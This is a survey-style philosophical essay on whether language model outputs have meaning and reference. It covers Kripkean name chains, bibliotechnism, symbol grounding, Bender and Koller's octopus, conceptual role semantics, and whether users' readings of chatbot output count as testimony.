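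Green's argument relies on what the philosopher J. L. Austin called a *phatic act*, which is uttering words as words of a certain vocabulary and grammar. Green could say "Mbwa anabweka", which is Swahili for "the dog barks", without knowing what it means. If he did so with some sensitivity to its grammar, the words would keep their Swahili meaning, and he might say something true without knowing what he had said. Dust that settled into the shape of the sentence would not contain any words. Models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words have their usual meanings. His argument covers words like "every" and "not", which nobody introduced by naming anything, while Koch's covers only names and words for kinds of thing.

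Sensitivity to grammar can't be enough, however. If a program invented its own vocabulary and grammar and printed "Mbwa anabweka" by coincidence, the result would not be Swahili. Green avoids this problem by speaking of a machine designed to convey information in a conventional language. But this brings the history of the language and the purposes of the designers back into the explanation, and Koch was relying on much the same things. In a later reply, Koch defends the Kripkean approach against Green's. Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, gives the designers a larger role. He denies that a model's names continue human chains, since they are produced without any intention to refer, but he thinks the outputs can still be true or false in a derivative way.

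Pepp (2025), in *Reference without intentions in large language models*, drops the requirement of an intention. According to Millière and Buckner, she argues that mechanical repetition can be enough to borrow a word's reference, and she supports this with cases in which people refer to something involuntarily and with young children's competence with words. A parrot that has learned to say "Obama" would then seem to produce a word that refers to Obama. This sounds less odd if the word refers to Obama without the parrot doing so.

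Emma Borg (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. In Millière and Buckner's summary, she holds that a model's outputs have the content that belongs to their expression types because they inherit links to earlier uses, through what she calls semantic deference to the community. She adds that models lack the "original intentionality" that agency and conscious understanding require. On this view, "A bat is stuck in the window" means what it means in English, whoever or whatever prints it. But English has two nouns spelled "bat", one for the animal and one for the club, so the sentence's meaning in English doesn't determine which noun a particular output contains.

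Cappelen and Dever, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), think that philosophers have modelled theories of reference too closely on human beings. They deny that a symbol's role in a network's calculations determines what it denotes. On their principle, a system can denote an object if that object is the *dominant causal source* of a set of information the system received in training. The name "Peano" denotes Peano if most of the information a model has absorbed under that name comes from him, through many writers, even if much of it is false. This principle can give a different result from Kripke's chain. Luke's one piece of information under the name "Peano" concerns a proof by Gödel, so Gödel has some claim to be its source. The problem is less likely to arise for a model trained on thousands of pages about Peano.

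Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a system has information about Peano only if it encodes that information somehow, and they think models encode only facts about tokens. They add that the causal link alone is not enough, because most effects don't represent their causes.

### Photocopies and new sentences

The psychologist Alison Gopnik describes language models as a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, combine this idea with the claim that models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and call the result *bibliotechnism*. If bibliotechnism is right, a model's text can have only derivative meaning. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word has basic reference to the poet because an agent produced it directly. On a photocopy of the page, the word refers to him derivatively,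 through its causal connection to what the biographer wrote. It would still refer to him if the page had blown into a faulty photocopier and been copied by accident.

Unlike photocopiers, models compose new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald use simpler programs to find out what a new sentence needs, besides meaningful words, to be meaningful. One program copies words at random from its data. Its "Shakespeare" refers to Shakespeare, but if it happened to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they judge that the sentence as a whole would mean nothing, because only chance put the words together. Another program replaces the name in an input sentence with a different one, giving "Plato was born in 1564". This sentence is false, and therefore meaningful, although perhaps nobody had ever thought of it. The second program reliably preserves the structure of the original sentence.

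Lederman and Mahowald propose that language models preserve *intelligibility*. Preserving grammar would not be enough, since a grammatical sentence can be nonsense, such as "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail". A string of words is intelligible in English if someone could understand an instance of it by following the conventions of English. An intelligible string can be false, and it can even be meaningless if the wind forms it in the sand. Lederman and Mahowald test whether a model is causally sensitive to intelligibility by asking how its outputs would vary with its training data. Models trained on intelligible text overwhelmingly produce intelligible text, and a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. They call this a rough test, neither necessary nor sufficient. They conclude that the words in a new sentence inherit their meanings from earlier uses,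 and that the sentence makes sense as a whole because the model preserves the intelligibility of its data.

### When a model invents a name

Lederman and Mahowald then raise a problem for their own theory. They asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, to choose a real historical figure, make up a new name for that person and list some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, criticised the French monarchy in a famous pamphlet, served on the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. They take the name to refer to Robespierre. If nobody had used the name for him before, it can't have inherited this reference from the training text. In their second example, a model creates even the things it names. It draws a picture out of typed characters, names the picture's parts and uses those names to describe it.

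Lederman and Mahowald look for a human intention that could give the new names their reference, and reject four candidates:

- The people who rate a model's answers in post-training have intentions, but models without this training can plausibly do the task too.
- The developers' intentions might work as they do for a thermometer, which can report a temperature that nobody has ever thought about. But suppose that one team built a model as a chatbot and another built the same model to measure the probability of sentences. It would be odd if only the chatbot's names referred.
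- The user might intend the name to stand for whoever fits the text. But the same request could reach the model by chance, from a program that generates random prompts.
- A reader can take the name to refer to Robespierre, as Cappelen and Dever's account of interpretation might allow. But if a frog had evolved to croak something like "rain" only on nights before rain, people could learn about the weather from it, and its croak would still not be an English word.

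Lederman and Mahowald answer that models may have intentions. On the standard theory, a person introduces a name by intending to use it for someone, and a model with intentions could do the same. To support this answer, they appeal to interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Accepting that models have intentions would mean giving up bibliotechnism, which denies that they have such states. Lederman and Mahowald also have some sympathy for keeping bibliotechnism and denying that the names models invent refer to anything. Pepp suggests an intermediate view, on which a model might have a primitive ability to have a particular object in mind without having full-blown intentions.

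The facts that ChatGPT listed don't obviously single out Robespierre, because Louis Antoine de Saint-Just sat on the same committee and went to the guillotine on the same day. If "Marion Starlight" does refer to Robespierre, something other than the printed description must connect the name to him. This could be an internal state that the model also uses when it writes "Robespierre". Researchers could look for such a state, but finding it would not show that it amounts to an intention.

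### The intention to defer

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept much of externalism but agree with Kripke about intentions. They say that a word borrowed without an intention to defer gets either a new reference or none. The aardvark example only partly supports this. The owner decides to use "Napoleon" for something else, which shows that a conflicting intention can break a chain, but not that a chain breaks when there is no intention at all. Green's argument against the weaker reading of Kripke's condition is more relevant. If a speaker told us that she had no intention of referring to anyone with "Barack Obama", we would doubt that she was referring to him. But this is a doubt about what the speaker was doing, and her words might still refer to Obama.

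Hattiangadi and Schoubye also require only a quite modest intention. In their version of the Peano case, a student called Lucy reads the false claim on a web page. She implicitly defers to the page's author because she acquired a concept of Peano by reading it and is disposed to use the name to express thoughts containing that concept. If she later called her aardvark Peano, she would need a second concept. Much of this could be true of a model, which also acquires internal states from text and uses them to print names. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that these states are concepts, so the disagreement is again about what the states are.

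They have a better objection to relying on a general intention to follow the community. Such an intention might determine that a speaker is using English, but not which "bat" she is using. A word's history has the same limitation, because the string "bat" in the training text traces back to both flying mammals and sports equipment. Lederman and Mahowald's random program copies "bat" from one particular place in its data, so what the writer meant there determines which "bat" it is. A language model usually has no such single source, because training combines the effects of many occurrences in the same weights.

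Mandelkern and Linzen discuss the same problem using "Kim won't eat the kiwi". They cite work showing that the model BERT's vectors for an ambiguous word cluster by sense. They also expect a model to give the names of other birds a higher probability when "kiwi" means the bird. This shows that an observer can often work out the sense without attributing an intention. Concluding that the model's word has that sense also requires holding that the internal state, or the surrounding text, determines which of the two histories the word continues. Stone and Stojnić hold something like this about internal states, and externalists who want the bat sentence to express a single proposition need a similar claim.

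### The many people called Muhammad

The problem is much larger for names. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that millions of people are called Muhammad, but a model has one vector for the name. There may be no single person who is the dominant source of the information behind that vector. If the dominant source is the boxer Muhammad Ali, then a chatbot that used the name while telling another Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer.

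As with "bat", the single vector is only the model's starting point. Green considers the name "Aristotle", which belongs to both the philosopher and the shipping magnate Onassis, and treats it as simply ambiguous. The likely referent is the philosopher if the text mentions the four causes, and the magnate if it mentions Jackie Onassis. Green accepts that in some cases there may be no fact of the matter about which man is meant.

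The bank's customer is a harder case, because he may not appear in the training text. His name probably reached the model during the conversation, from his own message or the bank's records. Koch thinks that a chatbot can pick up a name from a user's message and use it with the same reference for the rest of the chat. Cappelen and Dever's principle mentions only information from training, so the objection succeeds against the principle as worded. If a theory lets a chain pass through the prompt, the name can refer to the customer, but the theory still has to explain why the printed name continues his chain and not the boxer's. Evidence that the model printed the name because it occurred in the customer's message would help.

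### English*

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's last argument uses Lederman and Mahowald's own test to argue against them. Suppose the people who wrote the training text had spoken English*, a language with the same syntax as English but wildly different meanings, and their text had exactly the same statistical patterns. Training would plausibly have produced the same weights, and the model would have given the same outputs. Hattiangadi and Schoubye infer that models are not causally sensitive to intelligibility, but only to patterns that happen to go with it.

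The conclusion doesn't follow, because people who speak English* can still understand the text, even though the example changes what it means. A photocopier would also treat a page of English* like a page of English, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies normally have meaning. Each copy means what its original meant. An externalist can likewise say that if there were two identical models, one trained on English and the other on English*, each model's words would mean what they meant in its training text. The models would be like the speakers on Earth and Twin Earth, whose beliefs about "water" were the same although the word referred to different liquids.

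Hattiangadi and Schoubye can answer that the photocopier preserves something an author meant. They say a copy of *Silent Spring* has meaning because Rachel Carson's intentions gave her text its meaning and the copier did not significantly alter it. A model, however, can compose a new sentence that nobody has ever meant. The externalist must accept, as the case of English* shows, that only the origin of the model's training text, and nothing inside the model, makes its new sentence a sentence of English rather than English*.

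For many words, the argument does not apply to children. If "bat" were the English* word for a cup, a child would hear it when people passed cups around and would learn something different from an English-speaking child. A model trained only on text has no such experience of the things people are talking about.

But people learn many other words only from other words, which puts them in much the same position as the model for those words. If English* had swapped the names of Peano and another mathematician, Luke would have read the same sentence and formed his belief in the same way. Many speakers wouldn't notice if "elm" and "beech" had been swapped. Yet their words still refer to the right things. So if ending up in the same internal state either way showed that a word has no meaning, Luke's "Peano" would have no meaning either.

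Mandelkern and Linzen describe a person for whom every word is like this. Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, and his only contact with the world is a screen that shows him text and lets him reply. He learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". They presume most people would at first say that he has joined our speech community and is referring to Peano. Yet if his correspondents had written in English*, he would have seen the same text. Anyone who thinks Izzy's words have meaning but a model's don't must therefore find another difference between the two. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that Izzy has intentions, but then their objection depends on the claim that meaning requires intentions, and the English* example doesn't support that claim.

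It is also unclear whether English* is possible. People write about what happens to them and what they care about. If "bat" meant a cup and the other words kept their meanings, few people would have reason to write "A bat is stuck in the window", so the statistics would change. English* could keep every pattern the same only if its speakers lived in a very different world, or if the changes in meaning compensated for one another throughout the language. If neither is possible, the patterns in a large body of text reveal more about what its words mean than Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow.

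## Can the relations between words supply meaning by themselves?

If the patterns in a large body of text reveal a good deal about what its words mean, the relations between words that a model learns in training might be enough to supply meaning. The model might then not need to inherit meaning from the people who wrote the text. The main argument against this idea is older than language models.

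### The dictionary and the octopus

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asks how anyone could learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. Someone who already speaks another language might just manage it, as codebreakers do with ancient scripts, by drawing on that language and on their knowledge of the world. Someone with no first language would go endlessly from one meaningless string to another. Reading all of Chinese literature would not help, because it only adds more symbols. Harnad's *symbol grounding problem* is how a system's symbols can have meanings of their own, rather than meanings that depend on the people who read them.

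His solution connects only some words directly to things. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes by sight can identify the first zebra they meet from the description "a horse with stripes". *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) applies this to dictionaries. The circularity of definitions is harmless once a reader knows enough of the defining words, but we still need to find out how many are enough.

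Harnad was criticising programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. He did not count neural networks as symbol systems, and he expected them to help solve the problem by learning which features of an image go with a name. But a network trained only on text gets no images, and turning tokens into vectors does not connect them to anything outside the text. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Mollo and Millière, 2023) therefore raises Harnad's problem again for language models.

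Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intention that people can use e to convey. They define understanding as working out i from e. Training text contains the expressions without the intentions, so they think a model has no way to learn which intentions go with which expressions.

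Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is so good at detecting statistical patterns that it learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and starts answering A itself. As long as A only wants to chat about her day, the octopus can pass for B. Bender and Koller assume that small talk has a mainly social purpose, so coherent text is enough.

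Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it. The octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that. A may well be satisfied, but Bender and Koller say that she alone gives the reply its meaning. This assumes that the octopus's words have no meaning apart from what A reads into them, which is the point in dispute. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has nothing useful to say. This example assumes that nobody can solve a new practical problem without being able to match words to things.

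That last assumption has not held up well. When Bender and Koller gave a similar plea to GPT-2, a 2019 model, it answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Later models, including ones trained only on text, give sensible advice about bears. They learned from far more text than the octopus did, but Bender and Koller say the amount makes no difference, because people always have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. However, language models don't work by memorising replies. Millière and Buckner point out that the models produce text that is not in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount.

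Bender and Koller can give up the prediction and still argue that the octopus's word "coconut" has no meaning. Even an octopus that gave A excellent advice would be unable to pick out a coconut from a row of objects. But they must then assume that knowing what a word means requires being able to pick out what it refers to.

### Meaning as conceptual role

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the assumption that meaning requires reference. They favour *conceptual role semantics*, the view that a word or internal state gets its meaning from its place in a network of inferences and uses. One of their examples, from the philosopher Ned Block, is the equation f = ma, which states how force, mass and acceleration are related without exactly defining any of them. Most people can say little more about what these terms ultimately refer to, but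 their thoughts about the equation are still meaningful.

The same goes for more ordinary words. A postage stamp is, roughly, something you pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it. A stamp could be made of clear glass or be larger than a house, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. People who know the term have never considered most of these cases, so Piantadosi and Hill conclude that its referents can't determine the concept. The concept also changes when related concepts change. When credit cards became a form of payment, people knew right away they could buy stamps with them.

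Some meaningful expressions have no referent. Piantadosi and Hill mention "justice", "perpetual motion machine", "aphid-sized accordion" and "king of San Francisco". One can still reason that such a king would live in the Presidio. "Morning star" and "evening star" both refer to Venus, but people once thought they were two different things, so there is more to their meaning than their referent.

These examples show that an expression can have a meaning without a referent, but not that a whole vocabulary could. Aphids and accordions exist, so Harnad could treat "aphid-sized accordion" in the same way as "zebra". "Justice" is a better example, because it is hard to see how to define it in terms of things one can point at. The examples also don't refute Bender and Koller's definition of meaning, which allows for communicative intentions about abstract or hypothetical worlds.

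Piantadosi and Hill still count reference as part of a word's role, but an optional part. The octopus doesn't know what coconuts look like, but it knows other parts of the role of "coconut". Similarly, the word "water" had meaning before people knew that water was H₂O.

Piantadosi and Hill also have to explain how a model could learn conceptual roles from text. They argue that people's concepts produced the text, so a learner can work backwards from the text to the concepts, much as one can build a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement. Researchers can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a system with many dimensions from a record of one dimension over time, and text may be a similar record of thought. A model that assigns a high probability to people putting stamps on letters has learned part of the role of "stamp". The training data and the architecture don't determine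 how much of a role a model has learned, so researchers have to examine how its internal states relate to one another. Piantadosi and Hill cite a study in which a model trained only on text recovered key parts of the structure of colour space.

The comparison with the moon is incomplete because an astronomer already knows that the measurements are positions of an object in the sky. A model may reconstruct the pattern of relations among people's concepts, but the same pattern can fit more than one subject matter, so something besides the pattern has to make it a pattern of concepts about stamps and letters.

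### One truth table, two readings

Hattiangadi and Schoubye make an objection of this kind with the word "and" as their example. Conceptual role semantics looks most plausible for logical words, since they don't refer to things. Logic textbooks give rules for "and": from A together with B, infer "A and B"; from "A and B", infer A, and infer B. Many supporters of the theory hold that anyone disposed to follow these rules means conjunction by "and". Hattiangadi and Schoubye grant this for the sake of argument, and also grant that a model's outputs conform to the rules.

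They still deny that the model's "and" means anything. The rules are templates that describe conjunction only if A and B stand for something that can be true or false. An electronic AND gate has the same structure, since it outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. But 1 and 0 can be high and low voltage, or a bright and a dim light, and then neither its inputs nor its output are true or false.

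Even if one of the two values stands for true and the other for false, the table doesn't determine which is which.

| A | B | Output | Reading 1 as true, 0 as false | Reading 0 as true, 1 as false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | false, false: false | true, true: true |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | false, true: false | true, false: true |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | true, false: false | false, true: true |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | true, true: true | false, false: false |

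If 1 stands for true, the output is true only when both inputs are true, so the gate computes "and". If 0 stands for true, the output is true when at least one input is, so the same gate computes "or". Adding a component for "not" doesn't settle which reading is right, because turning 1 into 0 and 0 into 1 reverses truth and falsity on both. Piantadosi and Hill say that a symbol means "and" only if it combines in the right way with the symbols for true and false. The two readings of the gate show that this condition is not enough unless something else determines which symbol stands for true.

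The structure rules out many functions. As long as each value is read the same way throughout, the gate can't be computing "if" or "exactly one of". But it could be computing either "and" or "or", and studying the table further won't show which.

The way people use sentences determines whether a word means "and" or "or". Someone who accepts "A and B" is committed to accepting A, while someone who accepts "A or B" is not. If 1 marks the sentences that a person accepts, the gate computes "and". A conceptual role theorist can therefore include acceptance in a word's role. It is harder to say what acceptance would be in a language model. Printing a sentence doesn't establish that the model accepts it, since a model will also print falsehoods when a user asks for a story.

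Hattiangadi and Schoubye draw a stronger conclusion than the gate supports. They say that a model's "and" is meaningless because the sentences on either side of it express no propositions, a claim that relies on their earlier argument about intentions. A conceptual role theorist will reply that those sentences get their content from their own roles in the network. The gate shows that a very small structure has more than one interpretation, but it doesn't settle whether a structure as large as a language does too.

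There is some evidence that larger structures are less ambiguous. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) reviews studies that compare how different systems arrange the same concepts. In one, researchers matched a language model's vectors with a vision model's using only the similarities within each set, without knowing which word went with which image. With ten categories, they got up to 100 per cent of the matches right. A method that can handle larger problems labelled 51.1 per cent of the images correctly in a standard test, where guessing would get 10 per cent. Another study found that this kind of matching gets easier as the number of concepts grows.

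Bender and Koller had considered almost the same situation. They imagined a model trained on English text and a separate set of photographs, with nothing connecting the two, and thought it could not answer questions such as how many dogs in a picture were jumping. Matching ten categories is much easier than that, but the result suggests that text contains more information about which words go with which things than they thought.

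A match between a text-only model's words and images doesn't show that the words refer to the things pictured, because finding the match requires the images as well as the text. A match is also possible where there is nothing to refer to. Dragons don't exist, but Ramidi and Scharp point out that the English and Portuguese words for "dragon" occupy nearly the same position in their languages, close to the words for serpents and monsters, and that pictures of dragons are similarly close to pictures of serpents and monsters.

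### Holism, truth conditions and inference

Millière and Buckner briefly list other problems with conceptual role semantics, including *holism*. If the meaning of a word depends on its relations to all the others, any change to those relations threatens to change every word's meaning. For example, learning the new price of a stamp would change what a model means by "bat". Two people with different beliefs about bats could not disagree about them, because they would mean different things by the word.

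The natural reply is that two words need only have similar roles to mean the same thing, as the two words for "dragon" do. Researchers can measure how similar the corresponding vectors are, but they can't learn from any measurement how much similarity is enough. Piantadosi and Hill may not need a cut-off, since they think a concept's meaning gradually grows richer as a learner discovers more relations.

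Truth conditions are a more serious problem. "A bat is stuck in the window" implies that something is stuck and that the window is not clear. These implications relate the sentence to other sentences, but what makes it true is a bat and a window. Putnam's Twin Earth shows that a word's conceptual role does not settle what it refers to, because "water" had the same role on both planets but referred to different liquids. Block himself wondered whether conceptual role is a kind of content or only helps to determine content.

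One could say that a word's history determines what it refers to and that its role supplies the rest of its meaning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists these as separate replies to sceptics, but they are compatible. Combining them is probably the best option for a defender of conceptual roles, though it means giving up the claim that relations between words are enough for meaning.

It is also unclear whether a model learns inferences or only correlations. In text about animals, "bat" often occurs near both "cave" and "mammal", but a bat must be a mammal and need not be in a cave. Millière and Buckner raise the worry that a model's learned correlations only simulate inferences, because correlations vary in strength but can't be correct or incorrect, as inferences can.

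Part of this worry is testable. If a system follows what a sentence implies, its answers should change when a small change of wording reverses the implication. Bender and Koller cite a study in which the model BERT did very well on a test of arguments, then fell to chance when researchers added versions of the items with one part negated. BERT dates from 2018, and Piantadosi and Hill cite later models that solved complex quantitative reasoning problems. Such success is good evidence that a model does more than associate words, but it doesn't explain what would make one of the model's inferences incorrect rather than unusual. People correct one another, and the rankings used in post-training are also a form of correction. Mollo and Millière think these rankings can help give a model's internal states content about the world.

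### When a model meets more than text

*Agentic Large Language Models* reports a 2022 survey in which about half of researchers in natural language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial way. Many current systems don't fit that description because they also process images and sound, and use tools to run programs and edit files.

Contact with the world matters even for those who think that meaning is conceptual role. Block's version of the theory included links to sensory input and to behaviour. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) likewise argues that theories based on inference need some such contact. Pointing at an animal and saying "this is a cat" links perception to language, and there must be similar links from language to action.

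Bender and Koller's argument concerns training on form alone, so it doesn't apply to systems that also learn links between words and things outside text. They accept that a system could learn aspects of meaning from text paired with photographs, or from records of whether a conversation succeeded. Training on captioned images also resembles Harnad's proposal, in which a network learns to connect names with features of its sensory input.

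Suppose a model prints "A bat is stuck in the window" in response to a photograph of the animal, and would have printed something else if the photograph had shown a cricket bat. That is a reason to take "bat" to mean the animal, and it doesn't depend on which meaning a reader finds natural. Researchers could strengthen the case by changing the photograph and tracing the effect through the model's activations.

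In the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment of 1980, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the characters. Searle held that giving the system cameras and microphones would not produce understanding, because they supply "just more Chinese", as quoted in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025). An image reaches a neural network as a list of numbers, but light reaches a person's brain as nerve impulses, so the format of the signal can't be what prevents grounding. Unlike the entries in a dictionary, the numbers from a camera change when the scene changes. Searle could still insist that the man in the room understands nothing, but a word may have a meaning that its producer doesn't understand.

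Harnad thought that anyone who proposes simply attaching a camera to a finished symbol system underestimates how hard it is to pick out the things that symbols refer to. A grounded system must be able to tell things apart, identify them and describe them. A model could pass this test for bats and fail it for another kind of animal, so grounding may have to be established word by word.

Tools change the premise in a different way. Bender and Koller also imagine a model that learns from all the well-formed Java code on GitHub but never receives a program's inputs and outputs. They say that it can't learn what the programs do. Colleagues objected that the code includes tests that list inputs with the expected outputs. Bender and Koller replied that a learner could use these tests only if its developers had equipped it to recognise them. A model that can run the programs it writes doesn't need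 such tests, because it receives the actual results. These arrive as text, but they come from running the program rather than from what people have written about programs.

Bender and Koller include computer file systems among their examples of what communicative intentions can be about. When a user asks a model to delete a file and the model does so, its use of the word "file" is connected both to information about the file and to an action that affects it. Few words have such a direct connection. A model may have pictures of coconuts, but it can't open one, and it has no access to Peano except through what people have written or drawn. The meanings of such words would still have to come partly from their relations to better grounded words, as "zebra" depends on "horse" and "stripes", or from the history of their use.

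## What an output means to the person who reads it

A person who asks a chatbot about bats usually takes the answer to be about the animal, without wondering where the words get their meaning, and she may learn something from it. Four separate claims can be made about this exchange: that the output has a meaning, that the user finds a meaning in it, that she learns something from it, and that she understands what the system meant. Someone who concludes that the output had a meaning all along and that the chatbot conveyed it to her is running these claims together.

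Some of these claims can be true when others are false. A Swahili sentence has a meaning even when the person looking at it can't read Swahili. She can still learn something from it, for example that the chatbot has answered in the wrong language. Someone who makes out a word in the cracks of a pavement finds a meaning where there isn't one. Understanding what a system meant requires the most, because the system must have meant something, and on Grice's account that takes communicative intentions. Stone and Stojnić think that a chatbot's sentences have their ordinary meanings although the chatbot probably means nothing by them. If they are right, a user can read an output correctly and learn from it even if the system meant nothing by it.

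### Ersatz meaning

Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that outputs have any meaning of their own, so they need to explain why outputs seem to have one. They adapt an example from Putnam. An ant crawling across the sand happens to leave a trail that looks like the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window", and Sita finds it. Even if she knows how the trail got there, she will probably read it automatically, taking "bat" to mean the animal or the sports equipment, depending on which comes to mind. In effect, she pretends that a competent English speaker wrote the sentence, though if pressed she would readily agree that the trail itself has no meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the meaning a reader attributes through such pretence *ersatz meaning*, and they think it is the only meaning users find in a model's outputs.

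"Pretends" describes Sita better than it describes many chatbot users. Her readiness to take the meaning back shows that she was pretending, and plenty of users would not take it back. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, those users are mistaken. The meaning would still come from the reader, but it would be odd to call it a pretence.

A bigger difference is that people often do well to act on what a chatbot prints, whereas an ant's trail gives nobody a reason to check the window. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain this with the chatbot that answers the question about flying mammals. Its user reads "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly" as she would read a person's answer. She assumes that whoever produced it is rational and cooperative, and she uses the question, the earlier conversation and her general knowledge to choose between readings. With a person, these clues usually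 lead a hearer to what the speaker intended. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think a model's answer has no intended meaning to find, so a user who took "bat" to mean sports equipment would not be misunderstanding it. She would be choosing badly by their rule that, other things being equal, a reader should choose the interpretation from which she can expect to gain the most true beliefs or knowledge.

However, choosing a reading can't produce knowledge by itself. Sita could apply the same rule to the ant's trail and still have no reason to believe the result. But chatbots' answers to simple questions about animals, read in the ordinary way, are mostly true, largely because people who knew about bats wrote the training text. Like the people who learn about the weather from Lederman and Mahowald's frog, the user therefore has a reliable sign, although nobody has told her anything.

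This explanation makes it harder to hold that the reader supplies all the meaning. The outputs are reliable only when read as ordinary English, and the reader did not create the match between those sentences and the facts. That could be a reason to think that the output itself has the ordinary meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that a reliable sign need not mean anything in the way a sentence does.

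### Reading in good faith

A reader sometimes has to choose the more relevant interpretation of an output over the one that makes it true. If she always chose the one that made it true, she would never catch an error. Suppose the chatbot had answered, "No, a bat cannot fly." This is true of a cricket bat, but the user asked about mammals, so she should take the answer to be about the animal and reject it.

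The same problem arises with longer texts. Readers ordinarily presume that someone wrote a text in good faith, and that it is therefore mostly true and consistent. When two passages seem to conflict, they look for a way to reconcile them. This is sensible with a human author, who probably had one consistent picture in mind. A generated text may have no such picture behind it, and readers can then supply a coherence that the text lacks. If the methods section of a paper reports 40 participants and the results section reports 38, most readers will assume that two people dropped out. If a model wrote the paper, the two numbers may be unrelated. Readers can therefore miss falsehoods and contradictions that a more suspicious reader would notice.

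This warning can be right even if outputs have meaning, since a careless human author can also exploit a reader's good faith. A reader needs the presumption to work out which sense of "bat" an answer uses, so she cannot protect herself by giving it up altogether. She can use it to interpret a sentence and then set it aside when deciding whether to believe it.

If meaning comes only from readers, though, it is unclear what makes an output false. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, use the example "Peano taught in Bologna". If these words refer to nothing when a model prints them, the sentence is false only because of the interpretations that users give it. People would have to judge outputs through a contest between interpreters instead of against the rules of a language. Baggio and Murphy worry that this would undermine public efforts to check what models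 produce. They suggest that the characters that models simulate, though not the models themselves, might count as members of our linguistic community, but they don't conclude that the models' words refer to things.

For many sentences the worry is less serious than it seems. Anyone who knows English and knows that Peano taught in Turin will call the sentence false. Readers may supply the interpretation, but they have little choice about which one to supply if they are reading it as English. The worry is more serious for expressions that can reasonably be read in more than one way. Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer that delivery will be "quite quick", and the parcel takes two weeks. The customer was comparing it with other online shops, but the company says that two weeks is quick for furniture. If an employee had written the message, the customer could ask her what she meant. The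 chatbot will answer that question too, but on Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view its answer is another output that needs an interpretation. One solution is to borrow a standard from contract law, where courts often ask how a reasonable reader would take the words rather than what the writer privately meant. By that standard, a sentence can be false because of how a reasonable reader would take it, even if a particular reader takes it differently.

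### Is an output testimony?

People learn much of what they know from what others tell them, which philosophers call *testimony*. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out in a note that if outputs assert nothing, they are not testimony. They leave open how people then get knowledge from outputs, and whether a user who mistakes an output for an assertion still has a good reason to believe it.

Another argument against treating outputs as testimony allows that they may have meaning. A person who asserts something in public stakes some of her reputation on it, so others can track how reliable she is on different subjects. They can ask how she came to believe it, and the answer comes from the same mind that made the claim. She can keep thinking about it and change her view later, and she can say when she doesn't know. The argument is that nobody stands behind a generated text in these ways, so someone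 who publishes it as her own writing misleads her readers even if every sentence in it is true.

How much this matters depends on the text. The factors of a large number are as useful from a chatbot as from a mathematician, because anyone can check them by multiplying, but a restaurant review is of little use if nobody ate at the restaurant. Parts of the case have weakened as the systems have changed. Current models can look things up, run tests and correct themselves mid-task. Users can also track how reliable a particular model is, and the company that sells it has a reputation to lose.

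Leighton's *Do LLMs Speak?* offers material for a reply by separating responsiveness to norms from ownership of them. When a chatbot answers that the capital of France is Paris, users plan trips around the answer and infer that Paris is in France. They can also challenge it, and the model adjusts when they correct it. Leighton thinks this is enough for the model to genuinely participate in a linguistic practice. But the model does not own its claims, in that it does not treat them as commitments for which others can hold it to account. Leighton compares this to someone absent-mindedly scribbling "It's raining" without meaning to tell anyone anything. A passer-by who finds the note can still reasonably treat it as information about the weather.

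The reply shows that outputs can serve many of the purposes of testimony, but not that they are testimony, if testimony requires someone who is answerable for it. Leighton grants that models are not answerable. The value of adjusting under challenge also depends on what prompts the adjustment. A witness who changes her story whenever someone frowns at her is not much help, even though she is responsive.

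A language model's output may be more like an instrument reading than a witness's testimony. Someone who thinks a clerk types the station's departure board, when a computer fills it in, still learns when her train leaves. So a reader can be wrong about the source and still learn from it. The mistake does harm when it changes how much she trusts the source, for instance if she assumes that somebody has checked a claim that nobody has checked. A person who checks an output and then publishes it is giving her own testimony, and readers can hold her responsible for it.

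### How likely is "likely"?

A reader can choose the right sense of every word in a sentence and still take the wrong message from it. Kejriwal (2026), in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, imagines a doctor whose AI assistant describes a side effect as "unlikely". If the model uses "unlikely" for a much higher probability than she does, she could make a bad decision without finding the sentence unclear.

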